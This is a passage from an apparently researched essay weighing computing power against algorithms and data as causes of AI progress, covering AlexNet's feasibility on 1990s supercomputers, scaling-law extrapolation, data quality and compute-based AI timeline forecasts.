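Without extra images, the best NFNet had reached only 86.8%. Smith and colleagues see no strong evidence that vision transformers outperform convolutional networks in a fair comparison, and they conclude that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network.

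The match is approximate, because NFNet's training set was somewhat larger than the transformers' and its designers had optimised it for the TPU-v4. On the previous generation of chips, NFNet would have taken longer to train than two of the three transformers. Even so, much of the apparent difference between convolutional networks and transformers came from comparing an old convolutional network with a new transformer.

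### Extrapolation and tuning

The LSTM may be a similarly weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rates of LSTMs and transformers in the same way. They also found that two-layer LSTMs were no better than the single-layer ones they used, which agrees with earlier work on small language and acoustic models. But they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve the exponent. Their LSTM also traced errors back over only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer was trained on sequences of 128. The 32-token limit came from an earlier LSTM recipe and might matter more in larger models.

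A redesigned LSTM, the xLSTM, does scale well. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a transformer based on the Llama 2 language model in 672 training runs, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM had a lower loss at every compute budget. The comparison favoured it somewhat, because the training recipe was derived from an earlier xLSTM and the text sequences were long, which makes the transformer's attention mechanism require a lot of computation.

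The result suggests that recurrent networks need not scale badly, so attention alone can't explain the steeper slope. It is much weaker evidence about the total gain since 2012, because a team in 2012 with more compute would still have had only the LSTMs of the time. xLSTM dates from 2024, its recurrent layers can train in parallel, and it alternates them with the kind of layers that transformers use.

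Imperfect tuning can also make a gain appear to depend on scale when it doesn't. Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten optimisers and found that the speedup of the fastest ones over AdamW fell from 1.4-fold in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold in models with 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that similar optimisers keep their advantage if researchers adjust the learning rate and weight decay correctly as the network grows. A gain can therefore seem to shrink with scale if the new method's settings suit only small models, or seem to grow if the old method's settings get worse as models get larger.

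Extrapolation is the more serious problem. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho objects that the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so an estimate for the largest models extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM curve has to be extended even further. By the published estimate, an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2023 transformer, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run.

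Small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the estimated gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, within the tested range, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead kept the coefficient A fixed, which also changes the predictions within the tested range, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is more meaningful because it is consistent with the measured losses. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress, so that explanation is better supported than the estimate of 3,360.

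Newer experiments support the idea that changing a model's design can change the scaling exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted scaling laws to models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, including a design that adds layers during training. A run with eight times as much compute as the largest run in the fit had a slightly lower loss than predicted. This is a proper test of extrapolation, but it covers less than one order of magnitude of compute.

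The extrapolated total could also understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues assign mixture-of-experts designs a constant gain of at most 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute.

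### Better data as the explanation

Better training text is another explanation for the large measured gains. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments cannot measure its effect. Their estimate of a threefold gain from data comes from earlier comparisons, in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three. The developers of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain.

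In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that better data accounts for a large part of what researchers call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, a language model whose design and training set-up he considers practically identical to Llama 2's. Qwen3 performs far better, and he attributes this almost entirely to a larger training set with much more mathematics, code and material resembling the tests. He also points to the billions of dollars that laboratories spend on expert-written examples.

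Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison also combines better data with more data, and therefore more compute. A model trained on material that resembles the tests may also improve more on them than on other work. Millidge proposes a better experiment, which would train designs from 2022 and 2025 on data from 2022 and 2025 with the same amount of compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment. They chose one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and a collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was the OLMo-2 recipe and a large web collection filtered by a trained classifier. They judged the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions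 rather than by loss, because loss depends on the text used to measure it.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data alone gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and newer recipes alone a gain of 3.7. Patel and Han call the two gains mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. However, the compute savings overlap substantially. Together, newer data and recipes improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, rather than the 44 expected if the separate gains multiplied (12.0 × 3.7). Data accounts for about 72% of the combined gain and recipes for 28%, based on Shapley values on a logarithmic scale.

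This is the best direct evidence for Millidge's view, but the split could change with a different test. Training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions and computer code, gave worse results than training on the older Reddit-based collection, probably because the test questions reward knowledge of ordinary English prose. Patel and Han also tuned mainly the learning rate, so they consider the gains from recipes more uncertain than their error bars indicate.

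*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, gives a more even split for a single case, training a model as good as GPT-2. The cost fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in 2026, a 600-fold reduction. The post suggests factors of 8 for better data, 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods and 2.5 for more efficient code. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, so they show only that data could plausibly have played a large role.

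Unlike the gain from the transformer, the gain from better data may shrink as scale increases. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) compared models trained on unfiltered web data with models trained on the best 10% of it. Filtering helped at low compute budgets, but with enough training the unfiltered data gave better results, because by then a model trained on the filtered set had seen each example about 32 times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large language models with enough compute do best with no filter. These results apply when good data is scarce relative to compute. In the experiments on scaling exponents, switching to a collection of more educational text gave about the same gain at every scale tested.

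Patel and Han's results from small models might therefore overstate the value of filtering for the largest ones, and they probably understate the value of newer recipes. Many changes of method prevent training from becoming unstable or running out of memory as networks grow. Such a change may save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but could determine whether a run a million times larger succeeds.

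## Could the breakthrough have come earlier?

If a shortage of computing power held neural networks back, no research group could have afforded to train AlexNet much before 2012. The speeds and prices of older computers provide a rough test.

### AlexNet on the computers of the 1990s

The fastest computer of 1997 was ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories to run simulations for the US Department of Energy. TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, lists its speed that June as 1,068 billion operations per second on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large set of equations. At that speed, AlexNet's training would have taken

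4.7 × 10¹⁷ / (1.068 × 10¹²) ≈ 440,000 seconds

or about five days, roughly as long as it took on two graphics cards in 2012. At the machine's theoretical peak it would have taken 3.7 days. By November the machine had more processors, and the speeds in TOP500's *ASCI Red* entry bring these times down to 4.1 and 3.0 days.

Most programs run well below such speeds. OpenAI assumes that ordinary processors reach 17% of their peak when they train a network, about half of what it assumes for graphics processors. Results from Avalon, a cluster that Los Alamos National Laboratory built from ordinary computer parts in 1998, suggest this is reasonable. *Avalon*, by Warren, Hagberg and colleagues, reports that the cluster's largest simulation took 332 hours and 1.12 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is about 13% of the peak speed of the 70 processors it had at the time.

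With both assumptions, AlexNet's training would have taken this long:

| Machine | Time at Linpack speed | Time at 17% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| One processor from ASCI Red (1997) | 101 years | 440 years |
| Avalon with 140 processors (1998) | 112 days | 214 days |
| All of ASCI Red (June 1997) | 5 days | 22 days |

The first row is the closest to an ordinary laboratory's situation, because ASCI Red used 200 MHz Pentium Pro processors, which were also sold in desktop computers.

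Even 22 days is probably too optimistic for ASCI Red. AlexNet changed its weights after every 128 photographs, and the machine had 7,264 processors in June 1997, so about 57 of them would have had to share the work on each photograph. *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* (Mattson and Henry, 1998) lists 596 gigabytes of memory for the full machine of 9,216 processors. That was enough for the whole training set, since 1.28 million small colour photographs take up about 250 gigabytes. But each processor's share was only about 65 megabytes, and a single copy of AlexNet's weights needs 240, so the network would have had to be split across several processors.

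On Avalon, the slow links between computers would have been the problem. If each computer had kept its own copy of the network, it would have had to send 240 megabytes of weight changes after every batch, which would have taken 19 seconds over the cluster's 100-megabit links. Over some 900,000 batches, the waiting would have added up to more than six months. Larger batches would have reduced the traffic, but OpenAI dates the use of very large batches to 2016 and 2017. Training the network on a 1990s supercomputer would therefore also have required new training methods.

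### Cost and access

Training AlexNet would have been an exceptionally large computation for the time. Warren and colleagues describe their run of 1.12 × 10¹⁶ operations as one of the few scientific simulations ever to exceed 10¹⁶, and training AlexNet would have taken 42 times as many. In November 1997 only 12 countries had a faster machine than Avalon. Equivalent computing time on Los Alamos's own central machines would have cost at least $3 per processor-hour, or over $1 million for one AlexNet run at Linpack speed.

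Prices were falling quickly, however. Supercomputers in the early 1990s cost about $1 million per billion operations per second, according to a University of Kentucky press release. At that price, a machine able to train AlexNet in five and a half days would have cost about $1 billion. *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019) describes a neural network trained in 2000 at 163 billion operations per second on a cluster of PCs that cost $150,913. That speed is better evidence than a Linpack result because it comes from training a network. The cluster would have needed about 33 days to train AlexNet.

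A well-funded university group could therefore have afforded the computing needed to train AlexNet about 12 years early, if it already knew what network to train. Finding a good design would have taken much longer. If it took 50 full-length trials, they would have run for four and a half years on the cluster from the year 2000, compared with nine months on AlexNet's two graphics cards.

Later methods would have brought the date forward further. Hernandez and Brown found that the best network of 2019 needs 44 times less arithmetic than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, which comes to about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Avalon's largest simulation in 1998 used almost exactly that much. In principle, the physicists at Los Alamos had enough computing power to match AlexNet 14 years before it existed. The real run would have been slower, because the newer network uses processors less efficiently, but for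 this one task the lack of the method and the photographs was a bigger obstacle than the lack of computing power.

### The missing photographs

ImageNet came out in 2009. Its makers gathered candidate pictures with image search engines and paid people to check them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that opened in 2005. A team in 1997 would have had neither the pictures nor a cheap way to label them.

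Where suitable data existed, neural networks succeeded on the hardware of the time. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, report that their convolutional network was part of a commercial system that read several million cheques a day. Tens of thousands of training images were enough because digits are small and simple.

The breakthrough on ImageNet could not have come much earlier, because the dataset itself was recent. AlexNet's type of graphics card went on sale in late 2010, and the contest began the same year, so a team that had known exactly what to do might have won one or two years sooner. In speech, the limit was computing power rather than data, because the Switchboard recordings existed long before anyone could have trained a deep network on them in a reasonable time.

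Digital cameras, cheap disks and the web are also products of faster computers, as a defender of the compute-bottleneck thesis could fairly point out. But counting them broadens the thesis from training compute to information technology in general, so they don't support forecasts of AI that extrapolate training compute.

### Hand-designed features with more computing power

A fair comparison would also give the older image classifiers AlexNet's computing power. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with the winning entries of 2010 and 2011, so the evidence is indirect.

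The design of these systems suggests that they would have gained little from longer training. The computer learned only a simple classifier, and once it had found the best weights for its fixed features, more training would have changed nothing. Extra computing power would have had to go into more features, more detailed ones, or more photographs.

The contest results fit this. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, but the best entry with hand-designed features in 2012 had an error of 26.2%. Even if systems with hand-designed features had kept improving at the average rate for those two years, one percentage point a year, they would have needed about another decade to reach AlexNet's 16.4%. Different teams made these entries and nobody recorded how much computing they used, so the results show how error changed over time, not how it changed with computing power.

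Speech recognition experiments have measured how an older method improved with more data, though not with more compute. In the experiments of Maas and colleagues, seven times as much speech reduced the Gaussian system's error from 29.0% to 26.9%. If every further sevenfold increase cut the error by the same proportion, the system would need more than 3,000 times as much speech to match the smallest five-layer network trained on the original 300 hours. But in the Switchboard comparison reported by Hinton and colleagues, the older method matched a neural network with less than seven times as much speech. Because these estimates differ so widely for similar tasks, any equivalent estimate for photographs would be very uncertain.

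The division of credit depends on the result of the missing experiment. AlexNet's error rate was 9.8 percentage points lower than its closest rival's. If neither a convolutional network nor more computing power would have helped without the other, the Shapley value gives computing power 50% of the credit for that improvement. If more computing power alone could have cut the older systems' error rate to 22%, its share rises to 71%. If instead a smaller convolutional network could have reached 22% with the older systems' computing power, the share falls to 29%. The 22% figure is hypothetical, but the contest results don't rule out any of these cases.

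### Computing power spent on finding methods

All of these comparisons start from methods that were already known. But people find methods by experiment, and experiments need computers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) briefly notes that more compute lets researchers run more experiments to validate ideas about algorithms. If AlexNet's methods were found this way, part of the credit for them should also go to computing power.

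The best measurements concern a later period. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in training the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model for the original publication. Nine innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check with a few short runs. These nine still required a lot of hardware, since several concern how to divide a network among hundreds or thousands of processors.

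The other 27 range from 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, four times AlexNet's training compute, to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with a median of 2.8 × 10²¹. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 85 times as much as AlexNet, and would have taken ASCI Red well over a year.

The compute used to develop an innovation is also growing. Barnett estimates that it rises 2.5-fold a year and that the speed of the hardware used rises 2.1-fold. A dollar buys about 1.3 times more speed each year, so on a logarithmic scale cheaper chips explain about a third of the growth in hardware speed, and larger budgets explain the rest.

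Researchers did not necessarily need all the computing power they used, though. Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight of NVIDIA's H100 processors. He concludes that limits on computing power alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He adds that researchers with less computing power would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

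Half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress, because Barnett doesn't estimate how useful each one was. Gundlach and colleagues do so for two of them. They credit the transformer, which needed far less compute than the GPT-2 limit, with 72% of the gain in efficiency on a logarithmic scale. They credit 16% to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between network size and the amount of text, which took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP to establish, far above the limit. Going by these two, the most valuable idea was among those that needed less compute.

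However, the totals leave out failed experiments, later checks at larger scale and the earlier work that each innovation built on. Barnett therefore treats the totals as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. He also counts only innovations in open models, which excludes any that the leading companies kept secret.

### Ideas from small machines

OpenAI's analysis of training compute, although written to show how fast it was growing, has an appendix of important results that used little. Here they are as multiples of AlexNet's training compute:

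| Result | Year | Compute, relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data | 2013 | at most 0.001 |
| Word2Vec, which turns words into lists of numbers | 2013 | at most 0.08 |
| Adam, an optimiser | 2014 | at most 0.13 |
| Generative adversarial networks, which produce images | 2014 | at most 1.1 |
| Attention for translation | 2014 | 3.3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 16 |

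The figure for the transformer is lower than Barnett's because his covers every model in the paper. By OpenAI's upper limit, the training run for the variational autoencoder would have taken a single ASCI Red processor about five weeks, so the hardware of 1997 was good enough for it to have been invented that year.

The evidence is mixed on whether AlexNet's own ingredients could have come earlier. OpenAI estimates that a main experiment on dropout took one graphics card four days. The same Pentium Pro would have needed 40 years. But dropout also works on small problems. In Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 digit reader, the version with dropout would have taken the original workstation about 12 days, so somebody could have discovered dropout's benefit on that machine. They might not have pursued it, though, because a slightly better digit reader is a much weaker reason to adopt a method than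 a large gain on photographs.

One argument for the importance of computing power is that the methods had existed for decades and only lacked fast hardware. Another is that fast hardware made it possible to find the methods. The two arguments can apply to different methods, but not to the same one. Backpropagation and convolution fit the first, because researchers worked them out on very slow machines. The second is more plausible for the details of training, such as the scale of the starting weights, the amount of dropout and the number of layers, because nobody could learn what works in a large network without training large networks. If so, computing power deserves some credit for AlexNet's methods, though no one has measured how much.

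### The hardware lottery

In 1997 ASCI Red was already fast enough to train AlexNet, but the world still lacked computing power that was cheap, widely available and suited to neural networks. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) focuses on the need for suitable hardware. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example of an idea that repeatedly lost out is deep neural networks. She argues that most of their components had been in place for decades and that incompatible hardware was largely responsible for the delay in their success.

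Ordinary processors are poorly matched to neural networks. They handle complicated sequences of instructions well, but fetch their data from memory through a single narrow channel. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, repeating the same simple operation an enormous number of times, so the channel fills up long before the processor is busy. A graphics processor performs many such operations in parallel, because colouring the pixels of a video game requires the same kind of work.

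Engineers built special hardware for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, and the team that trained broadcast-news recognisers in 1999 relied on some of it. Hooker explains that it did not spread because custom chips were expensive, few people wanted them, and the projects shared no software. Ordinary processors also became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so custom chips soon lost their speed advantage. Even now, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop. The video game market funded the graphics processor instead, and researchers began to use it for neural networks in the 2000s.

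This history strengthens the case that computing power was a cause of the breakthrough. After 2012, compute grew partly because deep learning had succeeded. Before then, neural networks had almost no influence on the market for graphics cards, so the increase in speed came from outside the field and was largely independent of its progress.

However, it was possible to train networks with many layers on ordinary processors, although Hooker writes that it was not. The quad-core processor described in Dive into Deep Learning ran at about an eighth of the speed of AlexNet's graphics cards and would have taken well over a month to train the network. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010. At that rate, the graphics cards' eightfold gain, or three doublings, put researchers about five years ahead. That is a large effect, but most of the three-decade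 delay would have to come from slow growth in the speed of all processors, missing data or missing know-how.

Her most striking comparison is also somewhat weaker than it looks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats, and a year later, she writes, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics processors. The second team's summary mentions three machines for a network of that size, so she seems to have counted only one of the three. Even with three machines, the team used far less hardware than Google.

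Hooker acknowledges that nobody can easily tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Ideas that lose the lottery leave few results to judge them by. Her modern example is the capsule network, a design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors. That may be why few people use it, or the design may be less good. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about the transformer, because companies now optimise their chips for it, possibly at the expense of other ways of generating text.

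*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that algorithms can also influence hardware. Researchers can create a market for machines that are not yet common by writing algorithms for them. This would have been difficult with neural networks in the 1990s, when they had few customers apart from banks and post offices.

### What the participants say

In lectures in the mid-2010s, Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, gave four reasons why backpropagation had produced disappointing results in the 1980s: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers had set the starting weights badly, and they had used the wrong function in the units.

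Some of this agrees well with the measurements. Training AlexNet took about seven million times as much arithmetic as training the 1989 digit reader and lasted nearly twice as long, so its hardware was about four million times faster. ImageNet's training set was only 176 times larger than the digit reader's, although the first experiments with backpropagation used less data than the digit reader did. The speech experiments confirm that the starting weights were important. Using the right function in the units probably mattered less on its own, since Karpathy saw no substantial gain from it in the small network.

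Hinton made this list in hindsight, and he had earlier given a different explanation. In the abstract of *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, a talk he gave at Microsoft, apparently before AlexNet, he argued that a vision system with millions of weights would have to learn its features from unlabelled pictures, as the brain does. AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned only from labelled photographs. Hinton was among the people best placed to know what the field was missing, and he had expected it to be a new learning method. His later list is more believable because it contradicts that view and gives half of the credit to things that he and his students did not invent.

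Jürgen Schmidhuber considers hardware the most important factor. He has direct experience, since his team had trained large networks on graphics processors by 2010, two years before AlexNet. The hardware explanation also helps his side in the disputes over who invented what first, because it implies that AlexNet's creators invented little.

The founder of Thinking Machines, which sold a computer with thousands of simple processors in the 1980s, also attributes the delay to a lack of speed. In a Web of Stories interview he recalls that people tried neural networks on the machine, but that it was "thousands of times too slow". He says its design was close to what deep learning later used, and that only the speed was missing. Hooker, however, lists it among machines designed for logic programs and badly suited to neural networks. The founder has an obvious reason to remember his machine favorably,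 but if he is right, the amount of computing power mattered more than the kind.

Fei-Fei Li's emphasis on data carries particular weight because she held this view in 2006, six years before AlexNet, and a prediction that comes true is better evidence than an explanation afterwards. But her view only partly predicted what happened, since the ImageNet dataset alone brought only modest progress at first. In a 2024 interview at the Computer History Museum, Li herself said that neural networks, ImageNet and graphics processors came together in AlexNet.

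## What the shares change in forecasts based on computing power

Some forecasters predict when AI will reach a certain ability by extrapolating computing power. They estimate how much effective compute it would take to train such a system, then work out when a developer could supply that much. For this they need growth rates from the years after 2012, not an explanation of AlexNet. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has four adjustable inputs: investment in training, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute required.

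Suppose that hardware price-performance grows by a factor of h each year, spending by s and algorithmic efficiency by a. If the future system needs G times the effective compute of today's largest training run, the wait is

years = ln G / ln(h × s × a)

In this invented example, the gap G is a million. Hardware price-performance grows 1.6-fold a year and spending grows 2.5-fold, so training compute grows fourfold a year.

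| What grows each year | Wait |
|---|---|
| Compute 4-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 5.6 years |
| Compute 4-fold, algorithms 1.3-fold | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms 3-fold, compute fixed | 12.6 years |
| Hardware price-performance 1.6-fold, nothing else | 29 years |

On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 56% of the growth in the first row. That share does not by itself affect the forecast date. If compute grew sixfold a year and algorithms improved twofold, compute's share would be 72%, but the wait would still be 5.6 years. The split matters when one of the trends changes. If compute stopped growing, the wait would be 20 years under the 72% split, compared with 12.6 years under the 56% split.

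Even 12.6 years is too short for a millionfold gain if algorithmic gains depend on scale, because part of the measured threefold gain then comes from using the same methods in larger training runs. Forethought illustrates this with figures from one version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms improved efficiency 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but would have improved it only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute fixed therefore raises the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. At the slower rate, the 20 doublings needed for a millionfold gain take almost 22 years.

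Even that could be optimistic, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from one change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and other versions of the study give totals much smaller than 21,400.

### Chips, budgets and algorithms from 2012 to 2018

Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth of the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. They also divided the growth in compute between Moore's law and a combination of higher spending and more parallel processors, though only in a graph. A doubling every two years gives a factor of 8 over six years, which leaves 300,000 / 8 = 37,500 for the rest:

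| Source of growth | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 8 | 13% |
| Larger budgets and parallel machines | 37,500 | 67% |
| Algorithms | 25 | 20% |

The factor of 37,500 is a remainder, so it includes longer training runs, any improvement in chips beyond Moore's law, and some research. Hernandez and Brown point out that a researcher with a deadline needs money for many processors and a way to use them all productively, and they consider the second a scientific question. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that engineers at language model companies work hard to keep ever larger clusters busy, but an outsider sees only bigger models trained at the same efficiency and counts all of it as growth in compute.

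The money available to the whole field grew far less than the largest training runs did. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, less than sixfold. Much of the growth in the largest runs since AlexNet, which used two consumer graphics cards, must therefore have come from concentrating resources on single projects. Developers can't repeat that shift, because once a training run takes up much of a large company's budget, further growth requires a larger budget.

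Forecasts based on hardware alone miss most of the growth in effective compute, which rose 7.5-million-fold in six years. At the pace of Moore's law, that would have taken 46 years. Moravec extrapolated the computing speed that a fixed sum buys and compared it with his estimate of the brain's speed. In 1988 he expected human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. His method ignores larger budgets, which makes the forecast date too late. It also ignores the computing power needed for training, which makes the date too early, because the brain's speed indicates only what it takes to run a program. These errors could offset each other and leave a hardware forecast roughly right.

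The 300,000-fold trend may be too steep to describe the field as a whole. It implies that compute doubled about every four months. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, notes that later analysis with more data suggests about six months, in line with Sevilla and colleagues' estimate. At that rate, compute would have grown about 4,100-fold in six years. With the same figures for Moore's law and algorithms, the shares become 54% for budgets and parallel machines, still more than half, 28% for algorithms, and 18% for chips.

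### The biological anchors report

The best-known forecast of this kind is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* says the report treats compute as a key bottleneck, so it extends the compute-bottleneck thesis to the future. Cotra estimated how much compute 2020 methods would need to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would reshape the world economy. Her estimate was a weighted combination of several biological comparisons, including the computing done by a human brain and by all the brains in evolutionary history.

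She then assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every 2.5 years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the comparison. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's measurement, which found that the computing power needed to reach the same performance halved every 16 months. She also used a colleague's summary of Grace's survey, which suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative system, because nobody can yet measure progress on one, whereas image classification has a clear benchmark that many researchers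 can optimise directly.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, identifies Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress as her largest error. It compares her assumptions, and similar ones by the researcher Tom Davidson, with later estimates from Epoch AI. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that they improved threefold. The older forecasts had effective compute as a whole growing 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in the newer estimates.

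At those overall rates, closing a millionfold gap would take 10.8 and 5.8 years. Correcting only the algorithmic rate cuts the wait from 10.8 to 6.5 years, which is most of the difference. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time corresponds to a 1.7-fold gain each year. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's own adjustment therefore explains about 30% of her error in the algorithmic rate, and her choice of source explains the rest.

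Alexander attributes the slow progress found by Cotra's source to its easy target, since matching AlexNet left less room for improvement than advancing the state of the art does. This explanation is doubtful, because Erdil and Besiroglu found much faster progress with an equally easy target. Cotra's source covered a few image networks, and its rate may not have applied to language models.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, about 30 people with strong forecasting records predicted some of the inputs to Cotra's model and made different errors. They expected the compute needed to match AlexNet to halve every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra's rate for transformative AI. But they expected the price of compute to halve only every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years. With their numbers, Cotra's model gives a median date for transformative AI of about 2090, four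 decades later than her original one. Hadshar found that the spending forecast accounted for more of this difference than any of their other forecasts.

The tournament forecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates showed that this was too low. Forecasting compute therefore partly means forecasting what companies will pay, which can't be determined from trends in chips or algorithms.

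### Forecasts with automated research

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a steady rate. Davidson's 2023 model, from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, adds a feedback loop. As AI systems become able to do more tasks, they help improve both hardware and algorithms, which speeds up the arrival of better systems.

The model connects effective compute to the share of economic tasks that AI could perform. In Davidson's central estimate, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes 100 times more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another 10,000 times. Without any feedback, that second stage would last ten years if effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, but less than four if it grew 12-fold. The assumed growth rate therefore affects both when automation starts and how abruptly it arrives.

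With Davidson's original settings, AI could do all economic tasks by about 2040. John Crox reran the model in 2025 with newer figures, in *Takeoff speeds update*, and reported the effect of each change:

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | late 2034 |
| Full automation requires 2 × 10³² effective FLOP instead of 10³⁶ | 2032 |
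| Both changes | late 2028 |

Faster growth brings the date forward by about 4 years and the lower requirement by about 7, averaged over both orders of applying the two changes. The new growth rates therefore account for less than half of the shift, although Astral Codex Ten attributes the rerun's headline date of 2030 to them. The 2030 date is an average over several scenarios, and it allows for compute growth slowing because companies would eventually have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars each.

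The evidence for the lower requirement is much weaker than the evidence for the growth rates. Crox assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the work in AI research and development, then applied Davidson's estimate of the distance from there to 100%. He acknowledges that the starting figure is hard to base on data.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also combines a compute requirement with feedback from automated research. With its median settings, human-level AI arrives in 2034.

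The dates in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, started from a judgement. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's overall timeline was close to the median forecast that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, held when the team began writing. The team also built quantitative models, and in May 2025 one contributor collected estimates of software and hardware growth in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) for an updated forecast.

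The team's later model, the AI Futures Model, no longer uses the brain to set the compute requirement. It extrapolates the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues cite a doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The AI Futures team predicts when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because they estimated that the time horizon was now doubling about every four months.

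A forecast is less sensitive to the split between compute and algorithms if it states the requirement as points on a capability index. The AI Futures Project assumes that such an index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, currently by 15 points a year. Those 15 points correspond to a 12-fold increase in effective compute if it grows 12-fold a year, and to a 40-fold increase if it grows 40-fold. Either way, another 45 points take three years at the current rate. An error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress therefore cancels out unless the growth of compute or the pace of research changes.

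By summer 2026 the team had added two methods, one based on the revenue of AI companies and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the programming method, Kokotajlo starts from a speedup of 2 and assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months. The milestone requires a speedup of 20, so the wait is

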